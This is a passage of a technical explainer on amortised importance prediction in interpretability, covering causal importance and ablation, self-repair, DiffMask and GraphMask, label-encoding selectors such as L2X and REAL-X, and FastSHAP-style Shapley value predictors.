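# Amortised importance prediction: networks that predict which parts of a model matter on each input

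## Why train a network to predict importance

Amortised importance prediction is a technique from interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers train a second network that reads an input, or the activity that input causes inside the model being studied, and gives each part of the model a score. The score is high if the model's output depends on that part and low if the output would be the same without it. Some interpretability methods need these scores for every input in a large dataset, and the slower ways of getting them do not scale that far.

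Scoring importance separately for each input makes sense because a network does not need everything it has learned on every input. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a language model whose weights might encode that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. Deleting both facts from the weights should do no harm on a prompt that requires neither.

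### Components, masks and importance

Suppose one weight matrix in a language model is the sum of three simpler matrices: A holds the fact about Paris, B the fact about the sky, and C some general grammar. The language model is the *target model*, the trained network that the researcher wants to explain, and its weights stay fixed. A, B and C are *components*, a term for any part of the computation that a researcher can remove and score. Input tokens (words or fragments of words) and attention heads (the parallel units that move information between token positions in a transformer) also count as components.

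*Ablation* means removing a component, wholly or partly, and measuring how the output changes. A *mask* is the set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the components during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). The mask (1, 0, 1) turns the matrix into A + C, and (1, 0.3, 1) turns it into A + 0.3B + C. Neither mask should change the prediction on the prompt "The capital of France is". Researchers check this by computing the *reconstruction loss*, the difference between the masked model's output and the target model's. For language models, this is usually a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

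The *causal importance* of a component measures how far it resists ablation on a given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) defines it on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the component can be ablated by any amount, at 1 it cannot be ablated at all, and at 0.4 its mask may take any value from 0.4 to 1. In the toy case, A has importance 1 and B has importance 0 on the France prompt, and the two values swap on a prompt about the colour of the sky. The definition is demanding because every combination of masks within the permitted ranges must leave the output nearly unchanged, whether it removes all the unimportant components at once, a few of them, or a different fraction of each.

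A researcher can get importances for an input in three ways: ablate the components one at a time, search for a good mask by gradient descent, or run an *importance predictor*, a separate network already trained to output the importances.

### What single ablations miss

Ablating components one at a time, restoring each before ablating the next, gives misleading results whenever components interact. Two components can back each other up, so that either one suffices. They can also push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, so that their effects cancel. The table compares both cases with a pair that does nothing; the last column follows from the joint definition above.

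| Pair of components | Remove A only | Remove B only | Remove both | Importances of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | no change | no change | no change | 0 and 0 |
| Backing each other up | no change | no change | output changes | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |
| Cancelling out | output changes | output changes | no change | 1 and 1 |

Ablating components one at a time cannot distinguish a pair that does nothing from a pair that back each other up. Removing every component that looks unimportant at once, and checking the output only once, can miss two components that cancel each other out, because removing both may leave the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) counts both cancelling components as important for this reason.

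When part of a language model is removed, other parts often compensate, which is called self-repair. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help to write the correct name into the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model favours the correct name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to calculate self-repair for a single head. If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly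 to the correct token and removing it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired about 0.3.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. The usual account is that a dormant backup becomes active once the main component is gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) instead traces 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 case to two heads that lower the scores of copied names, and do so less when the three main heads are missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, generalise from this kind of head. In four language models judging whether statements are true, they gradually reduced a component's signal instead of deleting it. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main component. A component that switches on at a threshold would have stayed flat and then risen, so Ahmad and colleagues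 conclude that the opposition is always present and that ablation merely releases it. They picked the 81 directions for their link to words about truth and falsity, so the share that opposed the main component is weak evidence about networks in general.

The dispute has some bearing on importance scores. If a component already opposes the output in the intact model, removing it changes that output, so it should get a high score. A dormant backup can get a 0 as long as the main component stays. On either account, though, ablating components one at a time can understate how much the model relies on each one.

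Ablation effects fail to add up in less exotic cases too. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how a small language model closes an angle bracket, which it predicts with a probability of 0.547. Ablating one of two relevant components lowers this to 0.158, ablating the other lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The two single losses sum to 0.693, which is more than the joint loss of 0.501 and more than the original probability. On a logarithmic scale, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the single losses, so adding the single effects gives the wrong joint effect on either scale.

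Testing every combination of components directly is infeasible, because *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets to remove, and partial ablations make the number of masks infinite. Gong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of main components. This finds backup components well, but an analyst has to supply the set of main components.

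### What each route costs

Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 *subcomponents*. A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, and the subcomponents of a weight matrix add up to approximately that matrix. The model processes text in sequences of 512 tokens. A subcomponent can matter at one token and not at the next, so each one needs a separate importance value at each position.

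One-at-a-time ablation therefore takes 38,912 × 512 forward passes, about 19.9 million, for a single sequence. Only about 10,000 of the subcomponents were still in use at the end of training, and ablating only those would take about 5.1 million passes. Single ablations would still miss the backups, and testing every pair of the 38,912 subcomponents at just one token position would take another 757 million passes.

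Mask optimisation takes far less compute. It starts from a guess at the importances, runs the masked model, and adds the reconstruction loss to a penalty on large importances. Gradient descent then adjusts all the importances together, and the process repeats. Because each pass masks many components, interactions between them affect the loss, provided the procedure tries varied enough masks. Bushnaq and colleagues used 2,000 steps for one short prompt, "The princess lost her crown". Their training run processed 25.6 million sequences (400,000 steps of 64), and optimising masks for all of them at 2,000 steps each would take about 51 billion steps.

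That total is a rough guide, since a full sequence of 512 tokens might need more or fewer steps than a short prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a few hundred steps are usually enough, which would reduce the total to about 8 billion (at 300 steps each). But those shorter runs start from the output of a trained predictor, so the reduction is only possible once a predictor has been trained.

| Route | Work for one sequence | Work for 25.6 million sequences |
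|---|---|---|
| Ablating one at a time | 19.9 million forward passes | about 510 trillion forward passes |
| Optimising a mask | 2,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | about 51 billion steps |
| Running a predictor | one pass of the predictor | 25.6 million passes |

The predictor computes all 19.9 million importances for the sequence in a single pass. The units in the table are not quite comparable, because the predictor in this case is a larger transformer than the target model, requires the target model's activations as input, and also takes backward passes to train. These differences are far too small to close the gap of 2,000 to one. For a handful of prompts and a fixed set of components, however, optimising a few masks takes less compute than training a network.

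A second reason to train a predictor applies when the components are still being learned. In parameter decomposition, the family of methods to which both Bushnaq papers belong, the subcomponents are learned during training. Each training step masks the subcomponents that seem unimportant on the current inputs, then adjusts the rest so that the masked model better matches the target model. This changes the subcomponents slightly, so their importances must be computed again at each of the 400,000 steps. Optimising masks from scratch would require a complete optimisation run within every training step, whereas a predictor can train jointly with the subcomponents and only has to adjust to small changes.

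### Gradient attribution, the cheap alternative

Gradient attribution estimates the importance of each component without a second network. It multiplies the component's strength by the derivative of the output with respect to that component, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating it. One forward and one backward pass produce the estimates for all components.

The extrapolation is the weakness, because the derivative describes the effect of shrinking a component very slightly in the intact model, and full removal is a large change. For example, if two backups have strengths a = b = 1 and the output is a + b, capped at 1, shrinking either of them slightly changes nothing. Both therefore get an attribution of zero, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

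The first parameter decomposition method used gradient attributions to choose which components to keep on each input. In the 2025 paper on its successor, Bushnaq and colleagues dropped attributions, arguing that they are often poor approximations of true causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. They also judged it intractable to measure importance directly, so they trained a function to predict it.

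Gong and colleagues' results on GPT-2 small suggest that the derivative is not always the main source of error. They tested how well various scores rank the eight known backup heads above the other heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the intact model, the best gradient score reached 0.665, and actually ablating one head at a time reached only 0.603. A gradient score that compares the model before and after removing the three main heads reached 0.938, close to the 0.941 of their own ablation method. So for backup heads, the larger problem was measuring only in the intact model, which also affects exact ablation.

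### Amortisation and its gap

*Amortisation* means training a predictor once instead of running a separate optimisation for every input. The word comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics that fits an approximate probability distribution to each data point. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019), which credits the technique to Gershman and Goodman (2014), describes it as turning the optimisation for each sample into a regression problem, in which a network learns to map the data point directly to the answer.

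The price is the *amortisation gap*, the loss in quality of a predictor's answer compared with optimising for that input directly under the same objective. For importances it takes one line to write down. Let J(g, x) be the objective for importances g on input x, that is, the reconstruction loss plus the penalty on large importances, and let Γ(x) be the predictor's output. Then

gap(x) = J(Γ(x), x) − min over g of J(g, x).

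Direct optimisation chooses a new g for each x, whereas the predictor uses one set of weights for all inputs, trained to make J small on average. The gap is therefore never negative and rarely zero. A small gap doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because both terms use the same objective, and a mask fitted to one input can overfit it and score well for the wrong reasons.

Most measurements of the gap come from variational autoencoders, generative models in which an encoder network predicts the hidden variables behind each data point. In an example from *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018), the encoder gives a reasonable estimate in one pass, and gradient ascent on the same data point then finds a better one. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) splits inference error into the amortisation gap and the error from using too simple a family of distributions. The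 amortisation gap made up about half of the total error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a much larger share on the harder photographs of CIFAR. Larger encoders reduced this gap.

The design of the predictor can matter as much as its size. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses networks that infer a function from n observed points. One part of the amortisation gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the encoder simply averages over the points, and in proportion to 1/n² when it pools them in a richer way. Importance predictors solve a different problem, so these rates do not apply to them, but the results make it likely that a small or badly designed predictor is less accurate than it could be.

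Users of an importance predictor give up any guarantee about individual inputs, because a predictor with a small average gap can still be badly wrong on one prompt. If it assigns 0 to a component that the output needs, a researcher who ablates that component will see the output break. Assigning 1 to an unnecessary component is harder to notice, because the output stays intact and the explanation is only longer than it needs to be. A researcher would find this error only by optimising the importances for that input and seeing that fewer components are enough.

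## Predicting masks over input tokens and graph edges

The amortisation gap is measured against the mask found by direct optimisation, so any extra components in a predictor's mask count as a loss. Researchers at the universities of Amsterdam and Edinburgh built two importance predictors on nearly the opposite view. They argued that optimising a mask for a single input removes too much, and that a predictor trained on many inputs gives a truer account of what the target model used. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, which masks the input tokens of a language model. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduced GraphMask, which does the same for the edges of a graph.

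### DiffMask

The main target models for DiffMask were versions of BERT, an early transformer, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of a sentence or to find the answer to a question in a passage. DiffMask first runs the target model on the full input and records its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. At every layer a small classifier reads a token's original embedding together with its hidden state and outputs a vote, 0 to drop the token and 1 to keep it. The mask for token i at depth ℓ is the product of the votes so far,

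zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ × vᵢ⁽¹⁾ × … × vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾,

so a single vote of 0 removes the token. DiffMask then runs the target model again on the masked input,

x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b,

and compares the two outputs. The vector b is a baseline that stands in for dropped tokens, and it trains along with the classifiers. Multiplying by zero alone would assume that the zero vector carries no information for the target model, which may be false.

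Because the votes come layer by layer, DiffMask also roughly shows the layer by which the target model has identified a token as irrelevant. In one example, the question is where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl, and the passage also names the hotel where they stayed. In a 24-layer BERT model, DiffMask doesn't drop the hotel until layers 13 to 16.

A variant masks the hidden states of a layer instead of the input tokens, using a separate baseline for each layer, and recomputes the layers above it. The two versions can give different results for the same token. In sentiment classification, BERT doesn't need the special markers at the start and end of the sentence as inputs, but the hidden states at those positions are the most important. BERT can infer the markers from context, and it uses their positions to collect information about the sentence.

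### Near-binary masks with usable gradients

A mask of exactly 0 or 1 needs a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train it. DiffMask and GraphMask instead sample each mask from the Hard Concrete distribution, in two steps:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

z = min(1, max(0, l + (r − l)s)).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function, γ is the classifier's output and τ is a temperature that pushes s towards 0 or 1. The second step stretches s to an interval that starts slightly below zero and then clips it, which makes exact zeros possible. DiffMask uses τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1. With γ = 0, the draws u = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give masks of 0, 0.4 and 0.98, and 42% of all draws give exactly 0.

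Once u is fixed, z is a deterministic function of γ, and gradients pass through it wherever z is not clipped. The penalty on kept tokens has a gradient everywhere because it uses the probability that z is not zero. With DiffMask's settings, this probability is σ(γ + 0.32), which rises from 0.9% at γ = −5 to 99.5% at γ = 5. De Cao and colleagues started training near the upper end, with almost every token kept, and found this fundamental to good convergence.

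The same probability is the importance score after training, because any non-zero mask can leak the token's content. A score of 0.4 means that the classifier keeps the token in 40% of samples, whereas a causal importance of 0.4 is a lower limit on the mask.

Sparsity competes with keeping the output, and both systems settle the trade-off with a constraint. They minimise L0, the number of non-zero masks, while the divergence D between the original output y and the masked output ŷ stays below a margin m. In practice they train on

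max over λ, min over φ and b, of Σₓ [ L0(x) + λ(D(y‖ŷ) − m) ],

where φ stands for the classifiers' weights. The multiplier λ grows while the outputs differ by more than the margin and shrinks once they are close enough, so the researcher chooses how much error to tolerate and does not have to guess a penalty weight. DiffMask's margins are loose. It allows a KL divergence of 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering, and if the target model was certain of an answer, those values let its probability fall to 0.61 and 0.37.

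De Cao and colleagues tested the sampling method separately from amortisation by optimising a mask for each sentence, using sentences of up to 25 words, and comparing it with the best mask from an exhaustive search. The Hard Concrete masks were optimal for 33% of sentences, against 9% for REINFORCE, the standard way of estimating gradients for discrete choices.

A 12-layer BERT kept its performance on sentiment when the trained predictor masked 46.3% of the input tokens. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) went from 37.9% to 38.3%. The scores varied little between five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs.

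### GraphMask

A graph neural network computes a vector for each node of a graph by passing messages along the edges. In each layer, the message from node u to node v depends on the vectors of both nodes and on the type of edge between them. Node v then combines its incoming messages, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum. In a question-answering model, the nodes might be mentions of people and places, with edges between mentions that share a name or occur in the same document.

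GraphMask predicts a mask for each message, meaning each edge at each layer. It replaces a masked message with a learned baseline for that layer, using m̃ = zm + (1 − z)b, where m is the message, z is the mask and b is the baseline. Deleting the edge would also change how many messages the receiving node adds up, and the network may be sensitive to that number even when the message's content is irrelevant.

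The predictor is a network with one hidden layer. It takes as input the vectors of the two nodes and the message itself, and nothing from any later layer. Training adds the masks one layer at a time, starting from the top, and each step takes at most twice as long as an ordinary training step of the target model.

### Hindsight bias

Both papers give the same reason for not optimising masks input by input. A target model may have used a component even if it could have produced its answer without it. De Cao and colleagues call the mistake of assuming otherwise *hindsight bias*. A search that is given the model's final output can find a tiny subset of the input that happens to reproduce that output.

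The question about the Broncos is an extreme example. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input keeps essentially only the answer, "Stanford University", and drops even the question. BERT still returns those words, but the reduced input contains nothing else it could return. With the full passage, it needed the question to choose between several places.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested the argument on a task where the correct explanation is known. Each input consists of a query naming two colours and a star-shaped graph, with 6 to 12 outer nodes joined to a centre by coloured edges. The network must decide whether the first colour has more edges than the second. It gets every example right, which requires counting both colours, so a correct explanation keeps all edges of those two colours and drops the rest.

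| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask, trained predictor | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| GraphMask, mask optimised for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| Exhaustive search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |

Suppose a network predicts whether a graph has more black edges than blue, and its input has four black, three blue and two red edges. A search on this graph keeps only one black edge, because one is more than none, and misses the other six edges that the network counted. On a graph where the answer is no, the search keeps nothing. GNNExplainer, which optimises a soft mask for each graph, fails in the same way.

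These masks score better on the training objective because they preserve the output with fewer edges. The trained predictor scores much worse on this objective, so it has a large amortisation gap, but it gives a better explanation as a result.

Much of this is due to the design of the task. All nodes in the star start from the same vector, which encodes the query, so two black edges in one graph carry identical messages and GraphMask's predictor has to give them the same score. It cannot pick out a single black edge, nor can it tell from one message which colour is in the majority. Its input alone rules out the shortcut, regardless of its training on many graphs.

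That protection should weaken in the upper layers of a deep transformer, where the hidden states may already contain the answer. De Cao and colleagues' results for BERT are consistent with this. Masks based on early layers keep all the candidate answers, but by the final layers the question and the answer matter most.

The table also includes an information bottleneck method, adapted by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, that uses a trained predictor to read the two nodes and the message. It blends each message with random noise and produces no exact zeros. Its F1 was only 52.6, so amortisation is not sufficient by itself. Integrated gradients, which sums gradients as the edges go gradually from absent to present, reached 90.8 without a trained predictor, although it needed a threshold tuned on examples with known answers. The experiment is strong evidence against searching for masks one graph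 at a time, but much weaker evidence against gradient methods.

The single black edge would also fail the definition of causal importance used in parameter decomposition, because the definition permits a mask that keeps that edge and all three blue edges, which reverses the answer. All four black edges would need an importance of 1, but the blue edges could still get 0 because removing them only makes the black majority larger. Testing many combinations therefore removes only part of the hindsight bias.

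De Cao and colleagues also tested DiffMask on a counting task, in which a small recurrent network reads up to ten digits and decides whether one given digit occurs more often than another. They plotted the network's hidden states and found that its first layer separates the two queried digits from all others, so they took the correct explanation to be equal importance for every hidden state belonging to those two. They measured each method's distance from this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00, exhaustive search and integrated gradients both scored 0.27, and two methods that optimise noise levels for each input scored 0.18 and 0.24.

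With amortisation switched off for a sentence in the BERT sentiment model, the optimisation masked every hidden state at every layer. The baseline vector had been trained on that one sentence, so it could produce the right output by itself.

### What GraphMask found in real models

No one knows the correct explanation for a real model, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested GraphMask's explanations by removing edges. On WikiHop, a set of questions that require several documents to answer, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges of a three-layer graph network, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Removing a random quarter of the kept edges lowered accuracy to 55.2%. In a model that identifies who did what to whom in a sentence, GraphMask kept only 4% of the messages, and F1 fell from 87.1% to 86.6%. Removing a quarter of those messages lowered F1 to 83.1%.

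In the WikiHop model, 51.6% of the edges GraphMask kept as important were in the bottom layer and 19.6% were in the top layer, compared with 0.4% and 91.0% for masks optimised separately for each question. Removing every edge in the bottom layer reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing every edge in the top layer reduced it by 7, which supports GraphMask's result.

The size of those losses is harder to interpret, because masking every edge in all three layers left accuracy at 45.2%, while dropping only the bottom layer's edges left it at 33.1%. If the difference comes from GraphMask's learned baselines, some of the accuracy lost in the layer test is due to how the edges were removed, not to lost information.

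Scoring edges separately for each input also corrected an earlier conclusion about this model. Its developers had removed all the coreference edges, which link different expressions for the same thing, and found that these edges helped only slightly. Of the coreference edges GraphMask kept, only 2.3% joined mentions that simple name matching would also have linked, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges. The model seems to use coreference mainly where name matching fails, which an average over all questions does not show.

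### Masks that encode the answer

An older line of predictors fails in a different way. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which trains two networks together. The *selector* is an importance predictor that reads the raw input and chooses k features, such as words or pixels. The second network receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and learns to reproduce the target model's output. Most papers call it the predictor, but "reader" avoids confusion with the importance predictor. Both networks maximise

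E[ Σ_y P(y | x) log g(y | x ⊙ z) ],

where P is the target model's output, g the reader's and x ⊙ z the masked input. L2X samples its masks with a relative of the Hard Concrete distribution, by drawing k nearly one-hot vectors and taking the largest value for each feature.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. Its selector keeps each feature with a separate probability and is penalised for each one it keeps. The selector learns by trial and error, so a third network reads the whole input and provides a reference score to make the gradients less noisy.

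Chen and colleagues justify their objective as a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the target model's output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation holds only if the reader's output matches the true distribution of the label given the selected features. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) treats the same objective as a lower bound on the likelihood of the target model's labels. Under this second interpretation, a high score shows that the selector, which sees the whole input, and the reader can together reproduce the labels.

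Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the selector can fail by working out the label itself and passing it to the predictor through its choice of features, whatever those features contain.

Suppose a dataset has four equally common film reviews. "The plot never drags" and "The plot always works" are positive, while "The plot always drags" and "The plot never works" are negative. The sentiment depends on the last two words together, and neither word alone helps predict it. Let the score be the average log probability of the correct label minus 0.1 for each word kept.

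| Selection rule | Score with a jointly trained reader | Score with a reader trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last two words | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Keep "the" if positive, "plot" if negative | −0.10 | −0.79 |
| Keep nothing | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A jointly trained reader learns that a visible "the" means positive and a visible "plot" means negative. Its predictions are always correct, and the penalty for keeping one of these words is half the penalty for keeping the two words that determine the sentiment. Someone looking at the explanation would conclude that the classifier relies on "the". Keeping "the" for positive reviews and nothing for negative ones lowers the penalty further, to 0.05 on average.

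Jethani and colleagues prove the general case. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution for a jointly trained pair with a penalty on kept features selects at most one feature per input. One feature is enough because the choice of mask can encode the label. An image of 784 pixels allows 785 masks with at most one pixel kept, far more than the ten needed to encode a digit. Allowing up to two pixels gives 307,721 masks, enough to encode degrees of uncertainty as well.

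Training the selector and predictor together can also hide features that decide which other features matter. Consider troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pass only the scan to the predictor when troponin is abnormal and only the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which test it receives, so the explanation never needs to include troponin.

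### Training the reader on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, prevents the reader from learning the selector's code by training the reader on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. The selector trains against this reader but does not influence it. In the film example, "the" appears equally often in the reader's positive and negative training reviews, so "the" alone does not help it predict the sentiment, and the code scores worse than keeping the last two words. They also use a network trained in the same way, EVAL-X, to test the selections of other methods.

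The results were clearest on MNIST's handwritten digits. BASE-X in the table is a control that uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains its reader jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own reader | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached its 96% accuracy by giving its classifier one pixel per image. EVAL-X, given the same pixels, is little more accurate than guessing among ten digits. INVASE seems to have failed for a different reason, as it optimised poorly and kept much the same pixels whatever the digit.

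On three artificial datasets where one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections and 1.3% of INVASE's.

The one-pixel result is weaker evidence against L2X as Chen and colleagues used it. Jethani and colleagues chose the fewest features that kept accuracy within five percentage points of a model given the full image, and that rule favours the most efficient code. Chen and colleagues let L2X select more features and tested its selections on the target model. That model had never trained with the selector, so a code that only the jointly trained network could decode would have failed the test. Ten words were enough for a sentiment model to repeat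 its original prediction on about 91% of film reviews, and four of 49 image patches were enough to tell a 3 from an 8 in 95.8% of cases.

EVAL-X trains in the same way as REAL-X's reader, so it could share the reader's errors. To check for this, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of the 11 features in their artificial data, and REAL-X still came first. That check is hard to apply to images. If each of 784 pixels is kept with probability one half, about 392 are visible, and almost always between 350 and 434, so EVAL-X practically never trains on an image with one visible pixel or a few dozen. One pixel could not identify a digit anyway, but the measured accuracy for selections of moderate size depends on how well EVAL-X extrapolates.

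Two radiologists also compared the methods on 50 chest X-rays, judging which selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. They gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the runner-up. This shows that REAL-X's selections are medically sensible, but De Cao and colleagues had argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since a network may rely on features that no doctor would use.

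In DiffMask and GraphMask, the target model itself processes the masked input, so there is no separate reader. The target model's weights are fixed, so it cannot learn a code. Jethani and colleagues object that, in earlier methods of this kind, a masked input can be unlike the target model's training data, which makes the output hard to interpret. A learned baseline may reduce that problem, but because it is trained, it can also encode the answer, as in the BERT sentence whose hidden states were all masked.

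## Predicting Shapley values in one pass

GraphMask's predictor explained its target model better than masks that scored higher on the same training objective. This cannot happen with predictors of Shapley values, because their objective has a single best solution for each input, which is by definition the correct answer. Any remaining amortisation gap is therefore an error.

Shapley values are a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in the early 1950s. In a neural network, they divide the output among the components.

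### Averaging over every order

If we remove every component and add them back one at a time, each one changes the output by an amount that depends on which others are already present. A component's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

Suppose the output is 6 when C is present with at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise, so A and B can substitute for each other. Three components have six possible orders.

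| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The values add up to 6, the difference between the output with everything present and the output with nothing present. Shapley values always add up to this difference. Ablating one component at a time would give 0, 0 and 6 here, and miss both backups.

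With d components, and v(S) for the output when only the components in S are present, the average becomes

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (d−1 choose |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out component i.

A Shapley value is a share of the output, so it can be negative. Unlike a causal importance, it does not set a limit on ablation. A and B each have a value of 1, but removing both takes the output from 6 to 0. A component with a value of 0 may still be unsafe to remove. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two components is present and 0 otherwise, both have a Shapley value of 0, but removing either from the full model changes the output from 0 to 1.

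### FastSHAP

Computing the formula directly takes 2ᵈ evaluations of the target model, or about 10⁵⁹ for an image cut into 196 patches. KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, instead treats the Shapley values as the solution to a weighted least-squares problem:

minimise over φ: E over s of [ (v(s) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ for i in s)² ],

subject to the φᵢ adding up to v(all) − v(∅). The random subset s has a probability proportional to

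(d−1) / [(d choose |s|) × |s| × (d−|s|)].

KernelSHAP samples subsets and solves this problem separately for each input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained one network on the same squared error across all inputs. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input, a class and a random subset s of the input's features.
2. Run the predictor on the full input to get one value per feature for that class.
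3. Shift all the values by the same amount, so that they add up to v(all) − v(∅).
4. Add up the values of the features in s, compare the total with v(s) − v(∅), and adjust the predictor to reduce the squared difference.

Training does not require true Shapley values. Each subset constrains only a sum of values, but the average gradient over many subsets is the gradient of the full least-squares problem.

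In the three-component game, all six subsets of one or two components have the same probability. The Shapley values 1, 1 and 4 give an average squared error of 4, while the values from single ablations, 0, 0 and 6, give 6. The minimum is above zero because no sum of fixed values can reproduce an output that depends on combinations of components. A researcher who sees a training loss of 5 therefore needs to know the minimum to tell how much of that loss comes from the predictor's errors.

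If the predictor outputs 0, 1 and 2 in the same game, the total is 3 short of 6, so the shift in step 3 adds 1 to each value, giving 1, 2 and 3. The squared distance from the correct values falls from 5 to 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that the shift never increases this distance, although it can make an individual value less accurate, as it does for B here. On a census dataset, applying the shift both during and after training reduced the average error from 0.050 to 0.023, while applying it only after training gave 0.041.

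Gradients from single subsets are noisy, so for tabular data Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 subsets per input and paired each subset with its complement. The weighting favours very small and very large subsets. With 196 features, about 8.6% of the sampled subsets contain a single feature and another 8.6% contain all but one, while 0.17% contain half.

Most classifiers cannot process an input with features missing, so FastSHAP by default computes v(s) with a *surrogate*, a second network that receives the input with a special value in place of each missing feature. The surrogate learns to match the target model's output on the full input from random subsets of its features. As in REAL-X, using random subsets prevents the predictor from passing the surrogate a code. With ideal training, the surrogate returns the target model's average prediction over all inputs that share the visible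 features.

However, the surrogate changes what the values mean. If a target model reads only one of two identical features, the surrogate can recover the prediction from either, so each gets half the credit. Jethani and colleagues count this as a benefit because the values then reflect the information in each feature, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which features the target model uses. FastSHAP also works without a surrogate, for example by filling in fixed baseline values. On a bank marketing dataset, FastSHAP kept its advantage over sampling under all three tested ways of removing features.

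### The vision transformer explainer

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applied the FastSHAP loss to image classifiers that split a picture into 196 patches and process each patch as a token. Its method, ViT Shapley, removes a patch by blocking attention to its token in every layer. Removing up to about a quarter of the patches had little effect on the original classifiers' predictions, but removing more caused them to drift. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each classifier on random subsets of patches, with every subset size equally likely, and explained the fine-tuned version.

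The predictor starts as a copy of the fine-tuned classifier, a standard ViT-Base model. A new output head replaces the classification layer. It has one more self-attention block and three fully connected layers, and it outputs one value per class for each patch. Training updates all the weights, including the backbone's. In tests of the design, this version had the lowest loss, at 4.318. Freezing the backbone and leaving out the extra attention block gave 4.351, and training the transformer from scratch gave 4.341.

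Training on two consumer graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 60 hours for MURA, a larger set of bone and joint X-rays. The ImageNette run used 9,469 training images, 100 passes through the data and 32 subsets per image on each pass, which required about 30 million evaluations of the masked classifier. After training, explaining an image took 10 milliseconds.

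Covert and colleagues also proved that the loss controls the error. The average distance between predicted and exact values is at most

√(2H(L − L\*)),

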